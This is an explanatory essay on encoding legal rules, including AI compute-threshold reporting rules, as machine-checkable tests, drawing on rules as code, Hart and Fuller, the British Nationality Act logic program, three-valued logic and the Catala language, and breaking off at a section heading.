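# Translating legal AI rules into machine-checkable tests, and the errors that result

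## What it means to turn a legal rule into a test a machine can run

A machine-checkable rule is a legal rule written so that a computer can apply it to a set of facts and answer yes or no. Public agencies have long used such software to work out taxes and benefits, and a movement known as rules as code wants governments themselves to publish or draft legal rules in a form that computers can execute. Rules about artificial intelligence are newer candidates for this treatment. Several of them depend on quantities that a computer could in principle count, especially the amount of computation used to develop a model, and some proposals would build the check into the chips that do the computation.

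The basic unit of any such scheme is the predicate, a test that takes stated facts as input and returns true or false. For example, "Was this person under 18 on 1 July?" is a predicate that needs only a date of birth. Most legal rules are not written as predicates, so someone has to decide which facts matter, write the comparison in code, and supply the facts to the computer. Mistakes at each of these steps need different fixes.

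### What the AI rules count

A modern AI model consists of billions of numbers, called parameters, and a program that uses them to turn an input, such as a question, into an output. Training is the process of setting the parameters. In pretraining, the developer feeds the model a huge amount of text, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly after each batch so that the model gets better at predicting what comes next. Reinforcement learning usually follows. The model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the algorithm adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Jared Kaplan (2026), chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, describes reinforcement learning as the stage at which models learn to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful assistants.

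Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller, more specialised body of material. A hospital group might fine-tune a general model on clinical notes without knowing much about how the original developer trained it. Inference is the use of a model after training, when it answers questions and its parameters stay fixed. Training and inference overlap in reinforcement learning, because the model has to produce its attempts by inference before anyone can score them.

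The usual unit for this work is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one arithmetic step, such as multiplying two numbers with decimal points. FLOP here means a count of operations, though chip makers use a nearly identical abbreviation for operations per second, which is a speed. The work is done on AI accelerators, chips that carry out huge numbers of these steps in parallel. The best-known type is the graphics processing unit, or GPU. If an accelerator can perform at most 10^15 operations a second and a training job uses 40% of that capacity, 10^26 operations take about 69 million accelerator-hours, or 58 days on 50,000 chips.

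### One rule, from sentence to measurement

Suppose lawmakers want the government to learn about the most capable models, so they write a simple rule: "A developer must report any model that it trains with more than 10^26 operations." Real statutes define their targets at greater length.

Errors can arise before anyone writes code. Capability is hard to measure, so the drafters have used computation as a proxy, but a model trained with less computation can be more capable than one trained with more. In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report from a Chinese technology outlet. Even with flawless software and an exact count, the rule would leave those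 models unreported, while a developer who used 2 × 10^26 operations to train a mediocre model would have to file. This is called proxy error, which occurs when the rule as written catches the wrong cases for its purpose. Only the lawmaker can correct it. A programmer who lowered the threshold to 10^25 might serve the purpose better, but the code would no longer match the law.

The coding step looks trivial:

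```
def must_report(training_operations):
    return training_operations > 1e26
```

An encoding is a legal rule written in code, and an encoding error occurs when the code gives a different answer from the legal text on the same facts. Typing "at least" where the text has "more than" would be a harmless error, since no run will use exactly 10^26 operations. The variable `training_operations` could cause a more serious one. Suppose the programmer counts only pretraining in it, and a developer spends 0.8 × 10^26 operations on pretraining and 0.3 × 10^26 on reinforcement learning. If "trains" covers both stages, the developer must report, but the code returns false. Even informed readers can be unsure which stages a figure covers. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a note on the discussion site LessWrong, records that it took a follow-up post from McCandlish to establish that Anthropic's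 figure included reinforcement learning. If the statute itself leaves the point open, nobody can say whether the code is wrong until some authority settles what "trains" means.

The developer also has to estimate the total computation. One method multiplies accelerator-hours by the chip's top speed and by the share of time the chip was usefully busy, but that share is often assumed. If the developer assumes 40% and the truth is 35%, a recorded total of 1.1 × 10^26 corresponds to a real total of 0.96 × 10^26. The code correctly returns true for the figure it received, but because of measurement error that figure is wrong, and the developer files a report that wasn't required. Estimates from outside a company can be much further off. 机器之心 reported McCandlish as saying that people often overestimate the computation behind Anthropic's models.

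Better records would reduce the error but not eliminate it. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that AI companies log all their computing in GPU-hours and publish how much goes to each kind of work. They consider basic logging too easy to cheat, but argue that stronger auditing could hold the error to about 6% even when companies try to mislead the auditors. That figure applies to a company's overall accounts, but if the count for a single model had the same margin, no checker could confidently classify a run whose true total was between roughly 0.94 × 10^26 and 1.06 × 10^26.

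Adding the exception "unless the developer trained the model solely for safety research" would make the rule unevaluable, meaning that it needs a fact or judgement the checking machine cannot obtain. An accelerator does the same kinds of arithmetic whatever the researcher's purpose, so the machine cannot infer the purpose from the arithmetic. Dean and Larsen face this problem because their scheme depends on separating research that makes models more capable from other research. They propose a way to distinguish the two and would have companies label each workload accordingly. A computer can add up the labels, but a person with access to much more than the log has to judge whether a label is honest or whether a borderline project belongs under it.

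Whether a rule can be evaluated depends on what is applying it. A chip that counts operations cannot apply an exception for safety research, but an audit team with a database, interviews and the power to demand documents might apply it reasonably well.

### Rules as code

Governments met most of these problems in benefits and payroll law before anyone raised them for AI. The standard introduction to this approach, known as rules as code, is *Cracking the code* (Mohun and Roberts, 2020), a working paper for the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries. Mohun and Roberts proposed that governments issue an official coded version of some of their rules beside the ordinary text, and ideally write the two together so that problems found in one could lead to changes in the other. COHUBICOL, a research project on computational law, found no settled consensus on what rules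 as code is or should be. Barnes, de Koker and colleagues (2020) commented on the OECD draft, covering matters from statutory interpretation to the need for an impact assessment.

At present, businesses mostly translate the law into code themselves. A company's lawyers interpret the statute, its analysts restate the interpretation as business rules, and its programmers build those rules into software that outsiders usually cannot inspect. In its summary of the working paper, the OECD (2020) acknowledged that such coded rules are already widespread. Mohun and Roberts object that every firm has to interpret the same text separately, risking error each time, and repeat the whole process whenever the law is amended. With an official version, a payroll program could query the government's code over the internet, and an amendment would reach every user at once.

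A mistake in a single official encoding would reach everyone who uses it, and it would be harder to notice. When two payroll firms code the same Act separately and get different results, the difference is a sign that at least one of them is wrong. With a single official encoding, there is no second result to compare. Mohun and Roberts leave open whether the government would be liable to people who relied on faulty official code, and the legal status of such code was unresolved when they wrote.

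They also distinguish machine-readable law from machine-consumable law, which the term "digital law" tends to conflate. New Zealand's statutes are machine-readable because they are published in XML, a format that marks up the structure of a document so that software can process it. But a computer cannot use the XML alone to work out whether a particular homeowner qualifies for a rebate. For that, the rules have to be machine-consumable, which means written in code that software can execute. In 2020, no government had done this consistently or on a large scale.

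New Zealand also ran the best-known early trial. Over three weeks in 2018, tax officials, legislative drafters, a policy analyst and a programmer on loan from a private company worked through two existing Acts. They mapped the concepts in each Act, then drew a tree of the questions that lead to a decision. For the Rates Rebate Act, which helps people on low incomes with their local property taxes, they then wrote legal text, structured English and software code side by side. The Service Innovation Lab's *Better Rules for Government Discovery Report* concluded that the method works but that legislation is hard to code if it was not drafted with coding in mind. For example, the Holidays Act entitles employees to four weeks of paid leave but does not make clear what a "week" is for someone with irregular hours, so payroll software has nothing definite to compute.

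The printed examples don't support the team's belief that writing the versions together was "eliminating translation errors". In the legal text, a retirement village resident qualifies for a subsidy only if her unit is "not separately rated", meaning that it gets no property tax bill of its own. The code tests a variable for whether she has a residential unit, but not whether the unit is separately rated. A programmer may have included the missing condition in the variable's definition, but the code doesn't show this. The line just above the test also sets the variable to false, so the program as printed would reject every resident.

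The legal text gives the subsidy formula without brackets, as income minus a base rate of $15,000, divided by the number of dependants, times 10%, times the rates payable. For a household with an income of $25,000, two dependants and a rates bill of $2,000, working from left to right gives $1,000,000, while the usual order of operations gives minus $1,475,000. The code puts the last two factors under the division sign and returns $25. It also counts a household with no dependants as having one, with a comment about avoiding division by zero. This decides a question of entitlement that the legal text leaves open.

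The Lab presented the code as a very simple proof of concept and the formula as a simplification of the real one, and nobody's rebate depended on either. But this happened even though the drafters and the programmer were working in the same team, which is about as favourable a setting as an encoding project will get. A single worked example with dollar amounts would have revealed the error in the formula.

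France has gone further in putting rules as code to use. In 2011 its government developed OpenFisca, a platform for writing tax and benefit rules as code, and in 2014 it opened the platform to the public. The Open Government Partnership's *Open Calculation Models and Simulators* gives as reasons that ministries had been keeping separate models to themselves and that citizens should be able to see the rules and parameters that apply to them. Programmers write each quantity, such as income tax due, as a formula over other quantities, such as salary, and any website can send in a household's details and get the results back. By 2018 the French model held 3,963 coded elements of legislation. Mes Aides, a public website that uses the model, estimated a person's eligibility for 30 benefits in under seven minutes. According to the Digital Government Hub's *Digitizing Policy + Rules as Code*, programmers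 work with policy experts on the translation and can update the code as the law changes. This upkeep has to continue for as long as the rules are in force.

Coding a rule can also expose gaps in it. Mohun and Roberts describe a Canadian team that spent eight weeks in 2020 coding the rules on vacation pay and found that the regulations didn't specify how medical leave affects the calculation, although every payroll department has to decide this somehow. They are more guarded about rules that call for judgement, and suggest that the approach suits prescriptive rules that agencies apply repeatedly, such as eligibility criteria. A numerical threshold for AI training fits that description well, whereas a duty to take "reasonable" precautions calls for judgement.

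### Why check AI rules by machine, and what happens when a check fails

People who use a benefits calculator generally want the right answer, but a company subject to an AI rule, or a government bound by an international agreement, may prefer a wrong one. Much of the interest in machine checks comes from the distrust this creates. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of the AI company OpenAI, proposed that AI developers adopt common limits on their models and not cross each one until they can better understand and monitor AI behaviour. Each developer would have to wonder whether its rivals were keeping to the limits. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* acknowledges that outsiders cannot see what happens inside such companies, and proposes that independent human evaluators work there with access to the company's systems and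 data.

Evaluators are slow and few, though, and they learn developers' secrets. Dean and Larsen's log would hold an entry for each workload, listing its hours, chip type, model and user, far more than a team could read. A training run may be over in two months, so the model could already be on sale by the time of an annual inspection. Kaplan notes that AI developers rarely share even summary data about their training, and a predicate could in principle show a rival that a run stayed under a limit without revealing anything about the model's design. All parties would still have to trust whoever wrote the code and installed the meter.

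How serious an error is depends on what happens after the test returns a result. An advisory check passes the result to a person who decides what to do. Mes Aides is advisory, so a family wrongly told that they don't qualify can still apply, although some will give up. A blocking check acts on the result automatically, for instance by stopping a training job when the count passes 10^26. Some systems fall in between. In 2018, the Acts governing IP Australia, the country's intellectual property agency, were amended to let computers make certain decisions, with provision for review and appeal.

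Suppose a check covers 10,000 computing jobs a day and wrongly flags 1% of them. If the check is only advisory, a compliance office gets 100 queries to clear, most of which might take a few minutes. If the check blocks the jobs it flags, 100 lawful jobs stop, and developers lose time even if an appeal restores them. Missed violations may also be worse under blocking, if people assume that any job the machine allows is lawful.

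An advisory tool that lacks a fact can return "unknown" and refer the case to a lawyer, but a device that blocks training jobs must either let a job run or stop it, even when the meter has failed or the rule has an exception for safety research. Its designers must choose in advance which it does when facts are missing, and the sample rule above gives no guidance on that choice.

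## Arguments from legal theory and logic about which rules can be encoded

A check may have no answer because data are missing, or because the words of the rule don't settle the case even when every fact is available. A programmer who writes a test for a case the words don't settle decides something that the lawmaker left open. Philosophers and computer scientists have disagreed for decades about how much of the law is unsettled in this way, and so about how much of it a machine could apply.

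### Open texture

In 1945 the Austrian philosopher Friedrich Waismann asked what people should say about an animal that looked and behaved like a cat and then grew to a gigantic size. Definitions of "cat" don't cover this case because nobody had a reason to think of it. Waismann called this feature of ordinary words their porosity. According to *Friedrich Waismann's Open Texture Argument* (2023), the philosopher William Kneale gave it its English name, open texture. However tightly people define a term, there are still possible cases, perhaps very remote ones, in which there is no right answer about whether it applies. Margalit argues in *Open Texture* that this is because we cannot envisage every situation in which we might have to use the word.

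The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart brought the idea into law. His example was a rule that forbids vehicles in a park. A car is plainly a vehicle, but it is unclear whether a child's electric toy car or roller skates count. Hart argued in *The Concept of Law* (1961) that the people who wrote the rule had ordinary traffic in mind. They had not weighed the quiet of the park against a child's fun in a toy car, so whoever rules on that case has to make a new choice. He thought that such doubts lay at the edge of a rule and that most cases fell within a settled core.

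Lon Fuller, an American legal theorist, had already disputed the idea of a settled core in 1958, when Hart first used the park example. In Fuller's example, residents want to mount a Second World War truck on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. The truck is a vehicle by any dictionary definition, but keeping it out would not make the park safer or more peaceful. On Hart's approach, a program that returns "prohibited" for the truck is arguably faithful to the rule, and the fault is a proxy error for the park authority to correct. For Fuller, a rule's purpose is part of its meaning, so the same program contains an encoding error. Classifying the error in such cases therefore requires a view on how judges should read statutes.

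Other kinds of unclear rule are easier for a programmer to handle. "Heavy vehicle" is vague because it has borderline cases that everyone can foresee, and the park authority could fix it by writing "over 3 tonnes". *The "open texture" of language, vagueness, and context principle* argues that more accurate rules can cure vagueness but not open texture, which is only the possibility of vagueness. *Wittgenstein and Waismann's Open Texture* rejects equating open texture with the possibility of vagueness, and also faults Waismann for apparently assuming that only definitions can draw boundaries. The second criticism matters for encoding because a series of court decisions or an established administrative practice can give a word a firm boundary that appears nowhere in the statute, and a programmer working from the text alone will miss it.

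An expression is ambiguous if it has two or more separate meanings. If "trains" might cover pretraining alone or reinforcement learning as well, a programmer can code both versions and ask someone with authority to pick one. A rule can also grant discretion deliberately, without using any unclear words. "No vehicles without the keeper's permission" is plain, but it leaves the decision to the keeper. The philosopher Alex Silk argues that a theory of borderline cases does not settle whether judges have similar discretion when the language is unclear, or whether they change the law by using it.

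### The British Nationality Act as a program

*The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program* (Sergot, Sadri and colleagues, 1986) is the best-known attempt to encode a statute. The group, at Imperial College London, translated most of a 1981 Act that defines who is British into the programming language Prolog. A Prolog program consists of facts and if-then rules, and it answers a question by working backwards. It finds a rule whose conclusion would answer the question, then tries to establish each of that rule's conditions, continuing until it reaches facts that are in the program or that the user can supply.

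The Act begins with children born in the United Kingdom after it took effect, who are citizens if either parent is then a citizen or settled in the country. In simplified form, the rule looks like this:

```
X acquires citizenship on date D if
    X's place of birth is the UK, and
    X's date of birth is D, and
    D is on or after 1 January 1983, and
    P is a parent of X, and
    P is a citizen or settled in the UK on date D
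```

The first version of Sergot and colleagues' program concluded only that X is a citizen. To encode a later subsection, on people who are not citizens under the earlier ones, they had to record when and under which provision a person had acquired citizenship. They also had to add a date to "parent", because under the Act an illegitimate child can become legitimate when the parents marry, and only then counts as the father's child. They saw no alternative to this trial and error for legislation that already exists. The program eventually had about 500 rules, and how easily they could change it depended largely on whether they had happened to choose suitable predicates earlier.

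The Act doesn't define phrases such as "good character" and "sufficient knowledge of English." The group assumed that these conditions always held and attached them to the output, giving answers such as "Peter is a citizen, if he is of good character." They handled discretion similarly. One clause lets the Secretary of State, if he thinks fit, treat a limit of twelve months as one of six years. The group wrote one rule for the twelve-month limit and another for the six-year limit, which applies only if the Secretary of State has decided to use it. The program takes his decision as an input rather than predicting or imitating it.

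One student, Fariba Sadri, translated about 50 of the Act's 73 pages in two months without expert legal help. The group had chosen a favourable case, because the Act was fairly self-contained and, in the summer of 1983, no court decisions had yet complicated it. The pages they left out included provisions on decisions at the Secretary of State's discretion. They ran only a limited number of test cases, so the project is better evidence that a statute can be written as a program than that the resulting program was accurate.

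### Treating the unproved as false

Statutes often state a general rule and list the exceptions elsewhere. Logicians have built default logics for this pattern, in which the general rule holds unless a listed exception applies. Prolog gets a similar effect from negation as failure, which treats a statement as false if every attempt to prove it fails. For example, one section of the Act made certain existing citizens of the United Kingdom and Colonies into British citizens unless another subsection barred them. The program tries to prove that the bar applies and, if it can't, treats the person as not barred.

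This is safe only if the program has access to everything that could make the statement true, a condition logicians call the closed-world assumption. Sergot and colleagues found a provision where this assumption reversed the law's effect. The Act presumes that a newborn found abandoned in the UK has a parent who qualifies, "unless the contrary is shown". If nobody knows who the parents are, the program finds no qualifying parent and concludes that the child has none. It treats this conclusion as showing the contrary and refuses citizenship, although the Act grants citizenship when nothing is known about the parents.

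The group fixed this by letting the program conclude that a child has no qualifying parent only after someone has identified both parents and confirmed that neither qualifies. They also noticed that if the parents turn up years later and neither qualifies, the logic requires the program to withdraw the child's citizenship, which the drafters seem not to have provided for.

Robert Kowalski, a member of the group, returned to the problem three years later in *The Treatment of Negation in Logic Programs for Representing Legislation*. He observed that a programmer writes only the "if" half of a definition, and that negation as failure supplies the "only if" half whether or not the lawmaker intended it. He suggested allowing this inference only for predicates that someone has expressly declared complete. The Act contains such a declaration in a subsection providing that nobody can hold the status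 of British subject or Commonwealth citizen except under the Act.

Prohibitions produce a less obvious error. Under the Act, the Secretary of State must not deprive a person of citizenship on certain grounds unless he is satisfied that it is not conducive to the public good for the person to remain a citizen. Kowalski points out that if a programmer codes this as "if the Secretary of State deprives someone, then he is satisfied", the program will infer that he is satisfied from the fact that he acted, and the rule will not constrain him. The condition has to go into the rules that grant the power to deprive. The same error could occur with a rule that no developer may release a model without first assessing its risks, since a careless encoding would treat the release as proof of the assessment.

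Kowalski also found clauses that could not be expressed as if-then rules. One preserves the courts' power to hear cases about people's rights under the Act. It concerns the institutions around the statute and plays no part in determining whether someone is a citizen.

### The critics

In 1986 Philip Leith accused the group behind the Nationality Act project of having a "muddled view of the legal process". He restated his case in *The Rise and Fall of the Legal Expert System* (2010). In his view the group, like many lawyers of the time, had adopted Hart's picture of law as a body of mostly agreed rules with doubt at the edges. Leith thinks legal practice is closer to a contest, in which each side argues for its own reading of the facts and the statute, and the result depends heavily on the judge. A formal encoding fixes one reading at one moment. He asks the reader to imagine two litigants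 in court, each waving a printout according to which he should win.

Leith's evidence comes partly from interviews that he and John Morison carried out with barristers, who valued knowledge of procedure above knowledge of legal rules. The interviews are a skewed sample of law in use, because people mostly go to a barrister when they already have a dispute. A barrister in alcohol licensing, a field governed by statute, told Leith that "every single word of the statute has been defined in various authorities", because the clients have money at stake and will pay to argue small points. AI developers are in a similar position, so a threshold or other term in an AI statute may look clear today only because nobody has yet had a reason to pay for an argument about it.

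Leith's objections to the logic itself are weaker. He accuses Sergot and colleagues of representing legal causation with counterfactuals, statements about what would have happened otherwise, and equates these with ordinary if-then rules. But they treated counterfactuals as a separate difficulty. The Act refers to someone who would have become a citizen but for having died. To handle this, they worked out what the drafters meant and wrote extra rules for people who had died, a method they called extremely tedious.

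They had also said that they were not trying to simulate legal reasoning and wanted only to apply rules mechanically to individual cases. Leith quotes Kowalski's admission in 2001 that logic programming had failed to displace conventional programming languages, and takes this as a sign that enthusiasm for it had collapsed. But the admission concerns programmers' choice of tools, and a statute that suits Prolog could be coded in Java with more effort. Leith adds that supposedly working legal expert systems are little better than checklists. That is a serious failing in a product sold as a substitute for a lawyer, but a checklist might be enough to test whether a number exceeds a limit.

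Stamper (1991), in *The Role of Semantics in Legal Expert Systems and Legal Reasoning*, distinguishes bureaucratic reasoning, in which an official establishes the facts and deduces the consequences, from legal reasoning, which centres on what the words mean.

The La Trobe University group's comments on the OECD draft repeat some of this criticism more mildly. Barnes and colleagues warn that doubts about a provision's meaning come from many sources, some of which arise only after the Act has passed, and that plain drafting can reduce these doubts but never remove them. No Act is complete in itself, since lawyers read it alongside other statutes and the general law. Louis de Koker, one of the group, adds that coders can include only the exceptions they have thought of. Fixing the problem when an unforeseen case arises takes time and money, which he would subtract from the promised efficiency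 gains.

Jeffrey Barnes thinks how serious these problems are depends on the code's legal status. He does not see how binding code would be feasible, and argues that in Australia a law that stopped courts from deciding for themselves would breach the separation of powers. He sees more room for code that helps officials with routine decisions, or that works like the examples drafters sometimes include in an Act, where the rule prevails if the two conflict.

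### Rules, standards and determinacy

Lawyers distinguish rules from standards. A rule fixes the test in advance, as in "do not exceed 65 miles per hour", while a standard such as "drive at a reasonable speed" leaves much of its content for whoever applies it to work out afterwards. Legislatures can predict that the speed limit will sometimes give the wrong result. It forbids driving at 70 on an empty, dry road at dawn, which endangers nobody, and allows driving at 60 in thick fog, which may kill someone. Legislatures accept these errors because drivers can read the limit on a sign, police can measure a breach, and different courts will reach the same result.

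A compute threshold for AI models involves the same trade-off as a speed limit. A developer can work out before training starts whether a planned run will cross it, but the threshold will misclassify some models. How well this works depends on how much harm those errors do and how quickly the number goes out of date. Speed limits stay suitable for longer because cars and human reflexes change slowly.

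Lawmakers can combine a numerical rule with a standard that requires judgment. New York sets numerical speed limits and also forbids driving faster than is reasonable and prudent in the conditions. A program that checks only the number would wrongly clear a driver who stays within the limit but goes too fast for fog.

In *The Variable Determinacy Thesis* (2011), the legal scholar Harry Surden argues that computers can reach legal conclusions only where outcomes are relatively determinate, meaning that people can predict them because officials have few choices to make. Officials add uncertainty each time they choose which laws apply, how to apply them, whether to make an exception, or whether to reopen a settled matter.

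On this view, American income tax software works because tax officials keep to a known body of statutes, regulations and interpretations and don't routinely challenge people for relying on it. The Internal Revenue Service routinely accepts the software's results. Determinacy therefore depends on institutional restraint as well as wording, and the same sentence could be computable under one regulator but not another. Surden suggests that lawmakers could increase determinacy through meta-rules, or rules about how to use other rules. The subsection of the Nationality Act that closes off every other route to citizenship works much like a meta-rule.

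Surden calls determinacy necessary but not sufficient for encoding a rule. Everyone may agree that a rule bars lorries from a park, but a program connected only to a weight sensor at the gate cannot tell a lorry from a herd of cattle. He also cites a study in which constitutional experts correctly predicted 59% of US Supreme Court decisions and a statistical model predicted 75% without applying the law. Predicting what judges will do does not show that a rule settles a case.

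Surden thinks that in many contexts, perhaps most, making the law more determinate would sacrifice too much flexibility and fairness.

### Why true and false are not enough

The conditional answers of Sergot and colleagues suggest that a test could show doubt by returning a third value, "undetermined". The logician Stephen Kleene worked out how such values combine. An "and" statement is false if either part is false, true if both are true, and otherwise undetermined. The negation of an undetermined statement is also undetermined.

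The sample reporting rule has an exception for models trained solely for safety research. No report is due below the threshold, whatever the model's purpose. The table below gives the results for the other cases, and its last column shows the result if the software silently turns every "undetermined" input into "false".

| Over 10^26? | Solely safety research? | Report due, with three values | Report due, if undetermined becomes false |
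|---|---|---|---|
| true | false | true | true |
| true | true | false | false |
| true | undetermined | undetermined | true |
| undetermined | false | undetermined | false |
| undetermined | true | false | false |
| undetermined | undetermined | undetermined | false |

The substitution has opposite effects depending on which fact is uncertain. If the purpose is uncertain, the software rejects the exemption and requires a report, but if the count is uncertain, it waives the report. A developer just over the threshold therefore does better with a broken meter than with a working one. Nobody chose these policies, which result from how the programmer happened to phrase the conditions.

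A small change of wording can reverse the outcome. "A job may run unless it is dangerous" and "a job may run if it is safe" are equivalent if every job is definitely either dangerous or safe. If the software reads undetermined as false, the first rule lets an unassessed job run and the second stops it. Courts make this choice openly by assigning the burden of proof. In the Nationality Act, the words "unless the contrary is shown" put that burden on whoever disputes the foundling's citizenship. A programmer who leaves out the value "undetermined" also assigns a burden of proof, usually without knowing it.

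Kleene's scheme can leave a statement undetermined even when it is true in every possible case. Suppose safety researchers must file a short form and everyone else a long one. If a developer's status is undetermined, each duty is undetermined, and so is the combined statement "short form or long form", although the developer must file one of them either way. A program can avoid this error by trying each possible status and checking whether the result changes.

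It should also report why a value is undetermined, because better records can supply a missing total but cannot settle an ambiguous word.

### Arithmetic, classification and judgement

These arguments suggest sorting the terms in a rule by what it takes to apply them. Some terms, such as a date, an age or "more than 10^26", need only arithmetic once the facts are known. A machine can apply these completely, and the remaining risk is mostly measurement error.

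Other terms, such as "vehicle", "parent" and "training", need a classification. Software can handle the ordinary cases if someone supplies a definition or a list, but because these terms have open texture, it must also be able to return "undetermined" and refer the case elsewhere. "Good character", "reasonable" and "if the Secretary of State thinks fit" need a judgement, and software can check only whether an authorised person has made one and what it was. Some phrases, such as the EU AI Act's "significant generality", look like classifications but may need a judgement in all but the obvious cases.

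One rule can contain terms of different kinds. A compute threshold, for example, needs arithmetic for the number but a classification for "trained". Drafters can also replace a term of one kind with a term of another. The park authority could replace "vehicle" with "anything with a motor of more than 250 watts", and a sensor might then apply the rule without human help. But the new rule would let in horse-drawn carts and keep out a visitor whose powered wheelchair has a 400-watt motor.

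## Formalisation projects in tax and benefits law: the Catala language

Tax and benefits statutes depend heavily on terms that need only arithmetic, such as incomes, ages and dates, so they are the natural place to try translating law into code. Catala is a programming language designed for this. Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko (2021) describe its design, a proof about part of its compiler, and trials on American and French legislation in *Catala*. They intend it only for what they call computational law, where the statute already defines an outcome as a function of stated inputs and nobody expects officials to exercise much judgement.

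Merigoux and colleagues criticised how French agencies build such software. The legal department writes a specification in ordinary French, and the IT department turns it into code, often without going back to the statute. Programmers and lawyers at one large administration told the team that the specifications were often ambiguous, so programmers spent hours on the phone asking what they meant. The lawyers also wrote the test cases, and budget limits reduced their number and quality. In the worst case the researchers mention, contractors tried to modernise the French military's payroll, which has 174 bonuses and supplements, with little reference to the underlying rules. Some military families received a payment of three cents, and the state eventually scrapped the system.

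### Law and code in one document

A Catala file contains the text of the statute, with each paragraph followed by its code. Programmers call this arrangement literate programming. The code can stay in the order the legislature chose because the compiler, which turns source code into something a computer can run, works out which quantities to calculate first. If two quantities depend on each other, the compiler rejects the program.

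A lawyer and a programmer write Catala code together. Merigoux and colleagues don't expect lawyers to program alone, but want them to watch and review the work as it happens. Merigoux (2022) later reported that 106 pages of statutes and regulations on French housing benefits became 7,000 lines of code. The paired sessions took 50 hours, and legal research and miscellaneous programming took another 120. He put the total at one and a half to two months of one person's work.

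Before they calculate anything, the pair must list every person, date and amount that the law relies on, including those it never names. This is slow, but it reveals hidden assumptions early. If a statute sets a period of "2 years", for instance, someone has to decide how many days that is.

### How Catala handles exceptions

Programmers usually put special cases first and finish with a catch-all, whereas statutes start with the general rule. In *A Logic for Statutes* (2017), the US tax law scholar Sarah Lawsky argued that a form of default logic suits this style of drafting best. Merigoux and colleagues built Catala on that logic with her help.

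Every quantity in a Catala program has a general definition and any number of exceptions. In simplified notation, a definition with exceptions e1 to en, a condition c and a value v works like this:

```
< e1, ..., en | c : v >

exactly one exception applies        ->  the value of that exception
no exception applies, c is true      ->  v
no exception applies, c is false     ->  empty
two or more exceptions apply         ->  conflict error
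```

An exception can have its own exceptions, so the definitions of one quantity form a tree with the general rule at its root. The programmer marks which definition overrides which, so the program does not have to compare priorities while it runs. An earlier version of Catala ranked exceptions at run time. The team dropped this because it made the language nearly impossible to explain, and none of the statutes they had looked at needed it.

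When an exception applies, the program doesn't check the general condition c. Suppose an AI law gives developers 90 days to report a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, but only 15 days if the model designs proteins. If a programmer codes the exception as "15 days if the model designs proteins", the program will also set a deadline for protein models below the threshold, which nobody needs to report. The exception has to repeat the size condition to prevent this.

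### Empty results and conflicts as warnings

An empty result means that no provision supplied a value. If a benefit pays one rate for children under 14 and another for children over 14, the program returns an empty result for a child aged exactly 14, because the statute sets no rate for that child. A programmer using an ordinary if-else statement would probably have put the child in one group or the other without noticing the gap.

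A conflict occurs when two provisions apply and neither has priority. If the ordinary rate is €100, but single parents get €130 and parents of disabled children get €150, the text doesn't determine how much a single parent with a disabled child should get. Catala stops and points to both definitions. It would stop even if both exceptions gave €150, because its evaluation rule counts applicable exceptions without comparing their values. Merigoux and colleagues interpret a conflict as a sign of either a programming mistake or a serious flaw in the law, and the lawyer in the pair has to work out which.

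These warnings are useful because they expose a choice that would otherwise go unnoticed. But they appear only when somebody runs a case that triggers them, so a conflict can stay hidden until, for example, the first single parent with a disabled child applies. The programmer can also suppress a conflict by marking one provision as an exception to the other, which may be the right reading of the statute but is still a legal interpretation.

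In Catala, a yes-or-no question never produces an empty result, because the answer is false unless some rule makes it true. This default is meant to match how the law treats conditions. For a benefit, it means that nobody qualifies unless a provision makes them eligible. Predicates in AI rules are yes-or-no questions, so a missing rule would not trigger the empty-result warning. The program does abort, however, if it needs an input that nobody has supplied.

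### Section 121, worked through

Section 121 of the US Internal Revenue Code lets people who sell their home leave some or all of the profit out of their taxable income. A lawyer working with the team considered it one of the hardest sections of the tax code. Its opening paragraphs look roughly like this in readable pseudo-code:

```
# (a) Exclusion
the seller qualifies if, in the 5 years before the sale, they
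    owned the property for at least 730 days, and
    used it as their principal residence for at least 730 days
uncapped exclusion = the gain if the seller qualifies, otherwise $0

# (b)(1) In general
cap = $250,000

# (b)(2)(A) Certain joint returns
exception: cap = $500,000 if
    the couple file a joint return, and
    either spouse meets the ownership requirement, and
    both spouses meet the use requirement, and
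    neither spouse is barred by (b)(3)

exclusion = the smaller of the uncapped exclusion and the cap
```

Paragraph (b)(3) denies the exclusion to anyone who used it for another sale in the previous two years. The couple's return also requires paragraph (b)(2)(B), which applies when spouses file jointly but don't meet the conditions for the $500,000 limit. Their limit is then the sum of the limits each spouse would have had if they had never married, with each treated as owning the home whenever either did. The Catala version computes this sum by running the single-person code once for each spouse.

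Here are the results for a home that sells at a gain of $400,000, assuming that nobody has sold another home recently:

| Seller | Source of the cap | Cap | Taxable gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single owner who lived there for three years | (b)(1) | $250,000 | $150,000 |
| Couple filing jointly; one owned it, both lived there for three years | (b)(2)(A) | $500,000 | $0 |
| Couple filing jointly; one owned it, and only that spouse lived there | (b)(2)(B) | $250,000 + $0 | $150,000 |
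| First couple again, but the programmer forgot the word "exception" | (b)(1) and (b)(2)(A) both apply | conflict | no answer |

In the last row, the programmer mistakenly left out the word "exception", which would have given the $500,000 definition priority. The $250,000 definition has no condition, so it always applies, and the program reports a conflict error when the $500,000 definition applies too.

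The team had to settle two points even for paragraph (a), which is one sentence long. The figure of 730 days assumes a 365-day year, which comes from a Treasury regulation, not section 121. The periods of ownership and residence also don't have to overlap, so someone could rent a house for two years, then buy it and move out, and still qualify if they sell in time. This is clear in the code, which records the two sets of periods separately.

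Later paragraphs apply earlier ones to different facts. A widow or widower who sells within two years of a spouse's death can use the $500,000 cap if the couple met the conditions for it immediately before the death. The program therefore has to rerun the test for couples as of an earlier date.

The team encoded the section up to this rule, about 15% of it, in four two-hour sessions. They thought a small group could encode the whole Internal Revenue Code in a few years. Eight hours of work is little evidence for that estimate, although they had started with the most tangled part of a difficult section.

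An unfinished encoding is also risky to use. If a later paragraph of the law contains an exception that nobody has coded yet, the program applies the general rule and returns an ordinary-looking dollar amount without a warning, because default logic cannot detect a missing exception.

### The bug in the French family-benefits code

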